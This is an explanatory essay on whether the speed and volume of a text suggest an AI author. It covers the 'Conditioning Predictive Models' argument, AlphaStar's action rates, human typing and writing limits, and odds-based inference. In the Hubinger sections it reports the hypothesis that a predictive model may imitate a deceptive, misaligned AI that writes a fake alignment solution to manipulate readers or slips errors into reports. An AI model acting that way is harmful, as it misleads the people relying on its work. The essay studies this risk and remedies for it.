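# Speed and volume of output as evidence about whether a human could have produced it

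## Predictive models and the risk of predicting an AI author

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first pre-train it by giving it the opening of a document (a book, a news article, a forum thread, a piece of code) and adjusting it until it guesses well what comes next. One way to understand the result is as a predictive model, a system that estimates which text would most probably appear in the world, given the text so far. On this view, a document's origin affects its continuation, because a student's page continues differently from a professor's, and a person's from an AI system's.

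The speed and volume of output are among the clues to whether a human or an AI produced it. Suppose a request implies that one author wrote a thousand competent reports in an afternoon. No person is likely to have written them all, however ordinary each report looks, so a predictive model may continue as an AI system would. This concern rests on a more general argument from 2023, which dealt mostly with the quality of an output.

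### From a prompt to its cause

Predicting text accurately takes a good deal of knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a program can continue correctly only if it has learned long multiplication. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, it needs some model of Obama. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that a capable model must also represent the author's surroundings, since these affect what the author writes. They expect it to represent the immediate environment in some detail and the rest of the world more coarsely.

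*Conditioning Predictive Models* compares collecting training data to using a camera. Just as a camera turns a scene into an image, data collection turns the world into text, through what people put on the internet and what developers then scrape and filter. A predictive model estimates what this camera would show next, and it treats the prompt as something the camera has already shown. Text or other observations supplied this way are called a conditional.

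The model then infers which states of the world would most probably have produced the conditional, and the continuation follows from those states. Hubinger and colleagues call the first step "back inference", in which a later observation changes the estimate of an earlier, hidden fact. For example, if we know that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. The inference also depends on the model's other information. If a model with little information about Evan Hubinger is told that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he wanted to be near his family. If its training data showed that he grew up there, an earthquake becomes a better guess. Similarly, what a model infers from a large amount of text with an early deadline will depend on what its training data contained about how fast people work.

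Given an outcome, a predictive model favors the most probable cause. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, a request for a lot of paperclips leads to a person buying them in a shop, because that is the most likely way for the request to come true. It does not lead to a machine that turns everything into paperclips, although such a machine would yield more of them. The post also describes a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid hits the Earth. A strong enough model would have to work out details the prompt leaves open, such as how society has changed by then and how long before the impact communications fail.

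A user can condition a predictive model on observations, but not directly on the facts behind them. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work on a predictor attached to a security camera. The camera shows a diamond in a vault, but it would show the same picture if a thief had taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, a user can give a model a byline or other text attributing a document to a human, but this doesn't guarantee that a human wrote it. Metadata, such as a document's date or web address, can be stronger evidence than a claim in the body of the text, though somebody may have faked or mislabelled that too.

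Small changes to the text a model is conditioned on can visibly change its output. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). It wrote that no single solution exists. When they relabelled the document as a technical report from ARC, a research group in the field, the model wrote a report presented as a full solution. They think a document with this label is more likely to contain a solution, or at least to be presented as one. They could not tell whether the second text was the model's best attempt, and OpenAI had trained this version further after pre-training, which complicates the interpretation.

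This account does not literally describe the machinery. When a reader of the forum version of Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues' paper asked how much weight to put on the back inference, a co-author replied that it and the network of hidden states were "just conceptual handles" for thinking about a predictor. The useful claim is about behaviour, namely that the continuation should change when the most probable source of the prompt changes.

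### Why stronger output points to an AI author

The most probable source of a text may be an AI system. Hubinger and colleagues report an early hint of this from another version of GPT-3.5. The model produced a bland article on the future of AI and, at the end, named the author as "an AI writer". When the authorship line came directly under the title, the model filled in a person's name, Sophia. The article may have come to look machine-written by its last paragraph, or an authorship line at the end may itself be typical of machine-written articles. OpenAI's further training may also have biased the model towards calling itself an AI, and the researchers got different outputs when they repeated the test later. This is a single sample, so it is weak evidence.

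Their argument does not depend on it. They expect models to assign more probability to the AI author, the hypothesis that an AI system wrote the document, as AI improves. One reason is that AI systems will write more of what is on the internet, so any given article is more likely to be theirs. The other reason concerns quality, which they illustrate with a model conditioned on an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the most likely explanation for such a game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer. Even identical moves would point to different sources in those two years because computers had become able to play them, so the evidence in a piece of work depends on how people and machines compare as its possible sources.

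The same comparison comes up whenever a request goes beyond what people would be likely to produce by default. The main example in Hubinger and colleagues is a full solution to the alignment problem that appears one year from now. Human researchers are very unlikely to produce one that soon, so all the explanations available to a predictive model are improbable. One is that a deceptive AI wrote something that looks like a solution in order to manipulate its readers.

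A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An AI author need not be misaligned. But Hubinger and colleagues regard the range of texts that humans write, even rather unusual humans, as fairly safe, and they do not extend that judgement to what AI systems write, especially future ones. A model that predicts a misaligned author will produce its best guess at what that author would write, and this text can do harm even if the model has no aims of its own. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a human researcher doing their best to act exactly as a hostile superintelligence would, whose advice it would be unwise to take.

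This can happen even if the training data contains no misaligned superintelligence. It is enough, they argue, that the model gives some probability to one existing, and that the conditional raises this probability because people are unlikely to have done the work. Unless the user can find conditionals that keep the prediction on human authors, prediction would therefore be safe mainly in worlds where misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist, which were already safe.

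A reader who commented on Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argued that training data contain almost no examples of a misaligned superintelligence at work, so it would take heavy selection to get a model to imitate one, and the imitation would more likely be incoherent than brilliant. Hubinger granted that a literal prediction of a future superintelligence would take a lot of optimization, but he expects a gradual shift instead. As developers make models more capable, they in effect condition on capable characters, and the misaligned ones among these are "likely to be much scarier" than those seen so far. The reader's objection has force against the most dramatic version of the risk, but less when the work is ordinary, since a misaligned author would need no superhuman ability to slip an error into an ordinary report. The 2023 paper gives no figure for the share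 of predicted AI authors that would be misaligned.

### The "max human" level

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. A user could describe a world in which AI progress has stalled, for instance because a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories. Developers could train only on data from the past, or try to remove AI-written text from the training data. Each remedy is incomplete. In particular, no description of the future can lower the probability of a misaligned AI author below the model's baseline probability that such an AI already exists and can fake whatever the model observes.

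The last remedy on their list is to limit what the user requests. In its simplest form, the user treats a request as unsafe if it exceeds what a human would be likely to produce. They hope that careful conditioning can raise this limit from what a median person would do to what any conceivable person or group could do, which they call the "max human" level. Their example is any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, such as five years. Below that level, a human explanation of the output is possible, and the rest of the conditional can help make it the leading one. A request above that level practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI, because no human could have produced the output.

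A second reason for restraint is that requesting work beyond the model's own ability makes an AI author more probable without improving the output. Hubinger and colleagues propose listing conditionals, each less likely than the one before, measuring the model's performance on each, and stopping where performance stops improving.

They acknowledge that the restriction cannot make arbitrarily powerful models safe to use, because at some point a model's abilities will exceed those of any group of people. They hoped that the first models powerful enough to transform society would still be below the "max human" level, and that people could use those models to help align the next ones.

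### Human-level work in inhuman amounts

*Conditioning Predictive Models* is a theoretical proposal from 2023, supported by a handful of trials on models of that time. Developers now train most deployed models further, as assistants, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that a model trained this way is still a predictive model, with the reward acting as one more condition on its predictions. If the training instead produces an agent with its own objective, careful conditioning does not ensure safety. Marks and colleagues hold a related view, that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training and later training refines one of them, the assistant, but they are unsure how complete this account is. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that purely predictive training had continued to produce predictors as models grew substantially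 larger, but this observation covers only the first stage of training. Experiments are needed to determine whether current assistants infer an AI author from what a request implies.

The unit of measurement in the 2023 argument also leaves a gap. Hubinger and colleagues aim at tasks that are slightly or "narrowly" superhuman, and a footnote defines the term by the individual task. Under their definition, a system that can simulate many narrowly superhuman intelligences, repeatedly and for long stretches of simulated time, is still narrowly superhuman. This is a reasonable way to grade a system's intelligence, because a program that writes one memo as well as a good analyst does not become more intelligent by writing ten thousand.

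A conditional, however, includes everything the model can observe about the request, which may include dates, deadlines and the number of documents. If ten thousand memos carry one analyst's name and the same morning's date, no analyst could have written them all, even if each memo is within a human's ability. The "max human" level does refer to a group of people and a span of years, but the paper uses these quantities to mark how difficult a task may be. It does not work out how many pages such a group could write in a day, or what a model should infer from a request that implies more.

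They come close to addressing this question when they note in passing that a very improbable achievement is stronger evidence against human authorship when the time allowed for it is short, and that a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Both remarks concern research that would be remarkable at any speed. The same reasoning should apply to routine work that is remarkable only for how much of it there is and how quickly it was finished.

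## What throughput is and how a document reveals it

Throughput is the amount of output per unit of time. For written work, it is the volume divided by the number of people times the hours each of them worked:

throughput = volume / (people × hours)

If three people each spend ten hours on a 12,000-word report, their throughput is 400 words per person per hour. A document often reveals only one or two of the quantities needed to calculate this, which are the word count, the number of authors and the hours they spent. A word count without dates gives only the volume, but if we also know that one person wrote the document in an afternoon, we can estimate a rate and compare it with what people manage.

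### Five measures

An average rate leaves out a lot about how the work went, so it helps to separate five measures:

- the time taken for one document
- the volume finished per day
- the number of documents in progress at once
- the hours worked without a break
- the peak rate over a short burst, such as a minute

A record can look ordinary when measured by hours per document and impossible when measured by words per hour. Suppose a log shows that an analyst finished twelve 2,000-word reports on Tuesday, and that each took six hours. Six hours is normal for a report of that length, but twelve of them add up to 72 hours of work, so the analyst must have had several in progress at once. If all twelve were open from nine until three, the analyst wrote 24,000 words in six hours, or 4,000 words an hour.

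Either of the other two measures can be implausible for a human even when the hourly rate is modest. Someone who wrote 300 words an hour for sixty hours without a gap would have gone without sleep, and an editing log might record 500 new words in an hour, with 480 of them appearing in the same second.

### AlphaStar's average and its bursts

The gap between average and peak rates caused a public dispute in 2019 over AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays StarCraft II, a game in which players command armies in real time. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional players Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by five games to none each. Players' speed is usually measured in actions per minute. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the program averaged 277, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better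 decisions rather than faster clicking.

Critics called AlphaStar's matches unfair because of the program's superhuman speed and precision, Scientific American reported. One critic argued in an essay summarized by Boing Boing that its strategies depended on bursts of speed no human could match. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification that AlphaStar's effective bursts were sometimes faster than both players'. It also explained that TLO's average was high partly because he used rapid-fire hotkeys.

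Even the peak rate can mislead if it mixes different kinds of action. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average (180 against 270) and a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). But MaNa peaked early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar peaked in battle, when it was giving precise orders to individual units.

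Korzekwa then looked at 15 recordings of professional matches. The players often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat but typically peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. He could not say with confidence that any player exceeded 400 to 450 in combat once he discounted redundant actions and routine production orders. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds of combat on six occasions. Korzekwa judged by eye which moments counted as combat, so his figures are rough, but they support the complaint about bursts.

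DeepMind put a tighter limit on the version of AlphaStar that later played online. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) gives the limit as 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window, or 264 a minute, and confirms that the December version was less restricted. It also reports effective actions per minute, as counted by the game, for AlphaStar and its human opponents. The ranges below cover the three factions that a player can choose.

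| Effective actions per minute | AlphaStar, after the limit | Human opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 183–211 | 165–205 |
| Maximum | 571–823 | 873–4,166 |

AlphaStar now took slightly more actions per minute than its opponents on average, but its peaks were lower. These peaks can exceed 264 because the game and the limit count actions differently. The human maximum of 4,166 looks more machine-like than any rate AlphaStar reached, but it probably came from holding down a key, which Korzekwa notes can repeat a command very rapidly. A rule that treated more than 1,000 actions per minute as proof of a machine would have flagged some of the humans but not AlphaStar.

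Writing is similarly hard to count. A keystroke log includes typing the author later deleted, while a word count includes passages the author copied from elsewhere. Comparing a document with a human rate only works if both are measured by the same kind of output.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Throughput is separate from how good or difficult each piece of work is. The AlphaStar experiments show this to some extent. In a simplified training setup, Vinyals and colleagues halved the permitted action rate, and the program's rating barely changed, from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing the limit reduced the rating to 1,392, possibly because training then went more toward fine control of units than toward varied strategies. But the separation has limits, since restricting the program to a tenth of the normal rate reduced its rating to 1,145.

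The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) between three ways a system could far exceed people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes them as follows. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is especially good at jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

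The chess game and the alignment solution in Hubinger and colleagues' argument suggest an AI author because of their quality, while a thousand competent reports in an afternoon do so because of speed or numbers. The reports may not reveal whether one very fast writer produced them one after another or a thousand writers of ordinary speed produced them at the same time.

The difference matters because an organization can publish more by hiring more writers, without any of them writing faster. The definition of throughput should therefore include the number of people. For the same reason, one document finished in an impossibly short time can be stronger evidence than many documents finished on the same day. Extra people can account for the many documents, but they help much less with a single document if the work has to happen in sequence.

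### Stated time and running time

A document or its metadata may give or imply how long the predicted author spent on the work. This stated time is separate from running time, which is how long the machine takes to generate the text. Hubinger and colleagues describe giving a model an observation of a researcher starting a project, then having it predict an observation from one year later. To do this well, the model has to predict what happened to the researcher during that year. The stated time is a year, even if the machine generates the text in seconds.

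Only what is in the model's input can change its prediction, and the input normally contains no measurement of how fast the machine is running. The machine's speed therefore doesn't by itself make either an AI or a human author more probable.

Transcripts complicate this because they can include a running time in the text. Suppose a chat log timestamps a request at 10:02:05 and an 8,000-word reply at 10:02:40. A predictive model given this log can use the 35-second gap as evidence about who wrote the reply. Without the timestamps, it could use only the reply's length.

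The length of a message is a poor guide to how long the user took to send it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, distinguish the amount of text in a conversation from the elapsed time. A user may think for several minutes and type one line, or paste a long passage in a moment. In both cases, the model receives the text but not the time the user took. While generating a reply, a model could in principle estimate elapsed time from the amount it has written, if it had information about its own speed.

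They also tested whether models use timestamps. They gave six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. In one version, logs listed a shorter duration for the longer reply, and the shorter reply counted as the correct answer. Two small models, with seven and eight billion parameters, were right 27% and 48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two models trained to reason at length before answering were right at least 98% of the time.

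So a timestamp in the input doesn't guarantee that a model will give it the right weight, and weaker models may rely on length instead. Because the test asked directly about duration and all the replies came from language models, it doesn't show whether a model uses a timestamp to infer who wrote a document without being asked.

### Explicit and implied clues

Some parts of a document give its volume, time or authorship explicitly:

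- A timestamp gives the moment when somebody created, saved or published the document. A single timestamp gives no duration, and a publication date may come long after the writing.
- An edit history gives the times of successive changes. It is the most informative of these records, because it can reveal breaks, bursts and documents that were open at the same time.
- A byline gives the number of named authors, but not how long they worked or whether others helped.

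Other clues only imply these quantities. If a report mentions a meeting "earlier this morning" and carries the same day's date, its author had at most a few hours to write about that meeting. "Number 412 in the series" gives a count but no time period. A weekly series takes almost eight years to reach that number, whereas reaching it within a week would be extraordinary. A deadline reveals the time available only if we also know when the work began, since a report due on Friday may have been in progress for months.

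A byline and a date that are each ordinary can also be significant together, as when ten thousand memos carry one analyst's name and are dated the same morning.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that language models do not learn from text in strict chronological order, so when a document has no date, the model has to estimate it. The same should apply to how long an undated report took to produce, which the model would estimate from what is usual for reports of its kind.

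### One report under five metadata lines

The table shows the writing rates implied by a competent 8,000-word report when only the line of metadata above it changes. The rates assume one author and, unless noted, eight-hour working days, five days a week.

| Metadata line | What it implies | Words per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No date | No limit on the time taken | Unknown |
| Written over three weeks | 120 working hours | About 67 |
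| Written in one day | 8 working hours, or 24 without rest | 1,000, or about 333 |
| Written in four minutes | One-fifteenth of an hour | 120,000 |
| One of 600 published that day | 4.8 million words published, with the writing time and number of authors unknown | Unknown |

The first two lines give no reason to doubt a human author. With no date, the work could have taken as long as a person would normally need. Three weeks is enough time for research, drafting and revision.

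One day is harder to judge. A thousand words an hour is about 17 words a minute, so typing speed doesn't rule it out. A one-day duration is more plausible if the author had already done the research than if the day also had to include interviews and analysis. The line gives a duration, but it's unclear which parts of the work that covers.

Four minutes for the same text would mean 2,000 words a minute, far faster than anyone can type, so the time taken for this one document would rule out a human typist. That conclusion depends on exactly what the metadata recorded. If the four minutes were the time between creating the file and saving it, the author could have pasted in a finished text, and the metadata would show only how long the pasting took.

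The last line gives a volume and a publication date but neither the hours worked nor the number of people, so it could describe ordinary work or something far beyond it. If 600 authors had each spent three weeks on a report, each would have written about 67 words an hour. A single author working at the same pace would have needed almost 35 years of full-time work, but could still have published all the reports on one day. If that author had instead written them all that day, without sleep, the rate would have been 200,000 words an hour.

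## How much people can write in an hour, a day and a year

No one could write 200,000 words in an hour, but it is harder to judge whether a person wrote 1,000. That requires knowing the human range, which is how much a given number of real authors could write in a given time. Researchers have measured writing speed well over seconds and minutes, but the evidence for days and years comes mostly from authors' own reports.

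### Typing, composing and dictating

For *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), Dhakal, Feit and colleagues recorded 168,960 volunteers as each copied 15 short English sentences. The volunteers averaged about 52 words a minute, counting every five characters as a word. The fastest tenth typed more than about 78 words a minute, the slowest tenth fewer than about 26, and a few people reached 120 or more.

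Fast typists often press the next key before they release the last one, but Dhakal and colleagues observed a minimum of about 60 milliseconds between keystrokes. Someone who typed at that speed without pausing would produce 1,000 characters, or 200 words, a minute.

The volunteers came from a typing-test website and 72% had taken a typing course, so they may be faster than the general public. Older studies of professional typists found speeds of 60 to 75 words a minute. Power Systems Design reported that in a similar study of over 37,000 people, the fastest typed 85 words a minute on a touchscreen.

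People type more slowly when they have to work out what to say than when they copy. In *Complementing Text Entry Evaluations with a Composition Task*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2014) had 181 people copy sentences and compose short messages. They copied at 59 words a minute and composed at 38 to 50, depending on the task. They were slowest when writing for a particular situation, such as telling a friend at the airport that their bags hadn't arrived yet. The longest pause within a message averaged 4.1 seconds in that task, compared with 1.2 seconds for copying. Another group, whom the researchers told to think carefully before typing, wrote no faster, possibly because people think while they write.

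These rates are measured from the first keystroke to the last, so they exclude the time people spent deciding what to write. That time averaged about 7 seconds for freely composed messages, while people took 3 seconds between copied sentences. Including these pauses lowers the averages to roughly 45 words a minute for copying and 27 for composing. The messages were also very short, and none required research.

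A 1999 study by Karat, Halverson, Horn and Karat found lower speeds, with people copying text at 33 words a minute and composing at 19, according to a summary by Human Factors International, a usability consultancy. People therefore seem to average about 20 to 50 words a minute while composing, depending on the writer and the task.

People can write both quickly and well. For *The KLiCKe Corpus*, Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025) logged the keystrokes of about 5,000 American adults who each had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay. In the subset they analyzed, writers of higher-scoring essays tended to pause for less time and delete a smaller proportion of what they typed. Finishing a good essay in half an hour is therefore only weak evidence that a machine wrote it.

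Speaking speed, rather than typing speed, limits how fast a person can dictate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites a recommended rate of 160 words a minute for narrating an instructional presentation. An author who dictated at that rate for an hour without stopping would produce 9,600 words.

*How productivity improves in hands-free continuous dictation tasks* gives composing speeds of 8 to 15 words a minute with early dictation software, from studies published around 2000, compared with 125 to 150 for normal speech. Speech recognition has improved since, and dictating on a phone is now much faster than typing on one. The advantage is smaller when people compose the text themselves, which suggests that they spend much of the time thinking of what to say.

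### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that people are slow in a more general way. They estimate that human behavior proceeds at about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Their calculation for a typist who copies 120 words a minute is:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

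A character of English text carries only about one bit because a reader can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

By the same calculation, narration at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits a second. Zheng and Meister give similar figures for different activities, including about 5 for memorizing binary digits, 10 for professional StarCraft and 12 for inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded. The cube solver hardly moves during the inspection, so slow fingers can't explain the low rate.

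The measure counts only choices that affect the result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key adds information, but pressing the same key harder does not. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits a second contested and cites about 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages, a figure that Zheng and Meister also list.

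At one bit per character, the speech figure of 39 bits a second would mean almost 470 words a minute. People don't normally talk anywhere near that fast, so that figure must count information differently. This makes 10 bits a second a poor cutoff for deciding whether a human wrote something, and words per minute are easier to compare with a document. The 10-bit estimate still gives some reason to doubt that a better keyboard or microphone would make people write ten times faster.

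### Why the limit falls over longer periods

By his own account, the Victorian novelist Anthony Trollope wrote with a watch in front of him and required 250 words of himself every quarter of an hour. This is 1,000 words an hour, or about 17 a minute, written by hand. He thought three hours a day was as much as a person ought to write, and he spent about half an hour of that rereading the previous day's work. At his required pace, the remaining two and a half hours would produce 2,500 words.

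He also kept a diary for each new book and set himself a weekly quota of pages, counting 250 words to a page. The quota averaged about 40 pages and ranged from 20 to 112. The calculation below assumes he met these quotas every week.

| Weekly quota | Words per week | Words per day | Words per year, if kept up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, 20 pages | 5,000 | 714 | 260,000 |
| Average, 40 pages | 10,000 | 1,429 | 520,000 |
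| Highest, 112 pages | 28,000 | 4,000 | 1,456,000 |

Trollope wrote less in a year than his best daily pace would have produced. He reckoned that his daily routine, kept up for ten months, would produce three novels of three volumes each, but he never wrote three novels in a year. For much of his career he also worked at the Post Office, so his record is not that of a full-time writer.

Trollope's figures are also disputed. R. H. Super's 1988 biography dismisses his *Autobiography* as untrustworthy, according to the Victorian Web. The hourly rate is at least physically easy, since 17 words a minute is slower than the average composing speed in the 1999 experiment. Keeping up the routine for years is harder to believe or imitate.

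The average rate a person can sustain falls over longer periods because a day includes sleep and meals, a month includes days off, and a year includes time spent researching and revising books. Someone who typed 120 words a minute all year without stopping would produce 63 million words, about 120 times the yearly total from Trollope's average quota.

Thirty years at his average quota would come to 15.6 million words, less than three months of that imaginary typist's output. The total published under a person's name can be higher than what that person wrote, because ghostwriters, co-authors or software may have done some of the work.

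### How the limit rises with more people

Ten authors writing separate reports can produce about ten times as much as one. A single report is harder to divide. Suppose that it would take one person 40 hours. Ten of those hours go on steps that must follow one another, such as planning the report and revising the complete draft. The other 30 hours go on sections that several people could write at the same time. With n people, the shortest possible time is:

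hours = 10 + 30 / n

Three people would need 20 hours and thirty would need 11. Thirty people would finish less than four times as fast as one person, and no group, however large, could finish in under 10 hours. The formula leaves out time spent in meetings and making the sections consistent, so a real group would take longer.

### The range for one author

The table gives approximate limits for one person writing new prose without AI. The measured figures come from the typing experiments, and the others are estimates.

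| Period | Ordinary, in words | Exceptional, in words | Implausible, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 19–50 (measured, composing) | 78–120 (measured, copying) | Over 300 (estimated) |
| Hour | 300–1,000 (estimated) | 1,000–3,000 (estimated) | Over 10,000 (estimated) |
| Day | 500–2,000 (estimated) | 2,500–10,000 (estimated) | Over 75,000 (estimated) |
| Month | 5,000–30,000 (estimated) | 40,000–120,000 (estimated) | Over 1 million (estimated) |
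| Year | 50,000–250,000 (estimated) | 500,000–1.5 million (estimated) | Over 5 million (estimated) |

The ordinary estimates allow for pauses, checking facts and other work. Someone who kept up the 50 words a minute of the short-message experiment for an hour would write 3,000 words, which is the top of the exceptional range. The exceptional figures for longer periods are based on Trollope's account. Ten hours at his pace gives 10,000 words in a day, and the monthly and yearly figures are extrapolated from his average and highest quotas.

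The implausible limits are set high to avoid mistaking an unusually fast person for a machine. The limit of 300 words a minute leaves a margin above both the typing floor and the recommended narration rate. The hourly and daily limits are close to what someone would produce by dictating 160 words a minute for one hour and eight hours respectively, without pausing to think. A million words in a month would take about three and a half hours of such dictation every day. Five million in a year would take almost 14 hours of writing every day at Trollope's pace.

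Some rates fall between the exceptional and implausible columns, such as the 4,000 words an hour produced by the analyst who had twelve reports open at once. A person could dictate that much. But if each report also required several hours of reading and analysis, nobody could have done all that work in the time, which the word count alone wouldn't show.

### When typing is not the limit

For many kinds of work, putting the result into words takes only a small part of the time. If one person does each step in turn, the total is:

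time = thinking + waiting + (words / writing rate)

Thinking may take almost all the time spent on a mathematical proof. At 30 words a minute, a 300-word proof takes ten minutes to write down, but finding it could take months. Ten original proofs of hard problems in one morning would be much more surprising than 5,000 words of diary. This is true only if the problems are new to the author, because someone can write out a proof they already know as quickly as any other text. The limit for this kind of work depends on how hard each problem is, so no general table can give it in words.

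Experiments often require more time for waiting than for thinking. Suppose a 100-word laboratory note describes how cells grew over ten days, but is dated one day after the experiment began. Nobody could have observed ten days of growth by then, however short the note. An AI system couldn't have made the cells grow faster either, so a wrong date or an invented result is a better explanation than a very fast author.

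Programmers spend time thinking and waiting for tests to run, as well as typing. If the tests take 40 minutes, trying six versions of a one-line change one after another takes four hours of testing. A log that shows all six within an hour is inconsistent with that, unless some of the tests ran at the same time. But a programmer can also add thousands of lines in a minute by copying an existing library or running a code generator, so the number of lines is little evidence of speed unless we know how the programmer produced them.

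### Where human and machine speeds overlap

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a current model, in September 2026. In the model's "Max" setting, the first token of an answer takes 214 seconds to appear, according to *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The company puts the model's speed after that at 71 tokens a second, although another of its readings is 54.

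At about three-quarters of a word per token, a common approximation for English, 71 tokens a second is roughly 3,200 words a minute, more than ten times the rate that would be implausible for a person. But the overall rate includes the wait before the answer starts, so it depends heavily on the answer's length.

| Length of answer | Time, including the wait | Words per minute overall |
|---|---|---|
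| 100 words | 3.6 minutes | 28 |
| 500 words | 3.7 minutes | 134 |
| 8,000 words | 6.1 minutes | About 1,300 |

The 100-word answer arrives at almost the same overall rate as the short messages people composed in Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment, so its timing would be little evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote it. An 8,000-word report in six minutes is far outside the human range. The overlap also depends on the setting, since the wait before the first token is only about 2.5 seconds in Astra's "Low" setting.

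Tasks with many steps and little text can take a machine as long as they might take a person. Artificial Analysis reports an average of 19 minutes per task in its main set of tests. In simulated computer-use tasks, OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An office worker could easily produce a work log with entries of those lengths.

Over longer periods, the ranges of human and machine output stop overlapping because a machine doesn't need to rest. One copy of Astra writing continuously at 71 tokens a second would produce about 4.6 million words in a day, which is close to the limit above which a year's output is implausible for one person.

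## From inhuman throughput to an AI author

For a predictive model, the argument from an inhuman throughput to a misaligned author has five premises:

1. The model infers what produced the text it is continuing.
2. It uses clues about time and volume to do so.
3. The throughput is much more probable if an AI wrote the text than if people did.
4. An AI author was not a negligible possibility beforehand.
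5. Some of the AI authors that the model might predict are misaligned.

The argument fails if any one of these is false.

### Inferring an author and a speed

Training text comes from many authors who disagree with one another, but a single document usually has one author with fairly consistent beliefs. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model therefore predicts the rest of a document better if it infers what kind of author wrote the beginning. Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 of its articles without labelling the authors. When the network was halfway through a new article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy.

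A large language model may still be closer to a loose collection of habits about which words follow which, with no estimate of who the author is. Andreas acknowledges that real models infer authors less cleanly than his network did. In one of his examples, a version of GPT-3 continued a story about somebody who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died. The model added that the mother had always made it for them, which no consistent author would write. Hubinger and colleagues argue that predicting people well takes more than such habits, so models should depend less on them as they improve. Their argument is about very capable models and may not hold for current ones.

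A model could also infer an author from style and topic while ignoring how long the work took. Duration rarely affects the next word, so training may give a model little reason to learn how fast people write. But if its training data include chat logs in which thousands of words appear within seconds, it can learn to associate such logs with machines without calculating words per hour. Early models used dates unevenly. A version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when Hubinger and colleagues gave them dates after 2022, but it accepted an article about snow in New York in July.

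### Combining the evidence as odds

Odds compare the probabilities of two explanations. If there is a 1% chance that an AI wrote a document and a 99% chance that people did, the odds of an AI author are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the new odds:

odds of an AI author = prior odds × content ratio × throughput ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an AI rather than people wrote the document, before considering its content or how fast it was produced. They depend on things like its date and where it appeared. The other two factors are likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable the evidence is if an AI wrote the document than if people did. The evidence is the text itself for the content ratio, and the speed and volume of output, given that text, for the throughput ratio.

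The words "given that text" matter because an hour is a normal time for a 300-word note but very short for a long report. They also prevent double counting. A page full of typing errors already suggests haste, so a short writing time is less surprising if a person wrote that page than if they wrote a polished one.

A model that predicts well should change its predictions in line with this rule, even if it never represents the three numbers.

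### How probable an AI author is beforehand

Much of what appears online could now realistically have an AI author. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites in the web's network of links, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least central, which include small businesses and personal sites. Government and university sites had less AI text than commercial ones.

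A share of 24% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 3, so prior odds of 1 to 99 would be cautious for a recent web page. This comparison is rough, partly because the 24% includes pages that a person wrote and an AI edited. Some detector errors also probably remain, since Visokay and colleagues estimate shares of 0.8% to 4.9% for 2019, depending on how central the site was, when hardly any AI text existed. A predictive model's own prior also depends on its training data, which may be older or contain less AI text than the current web.

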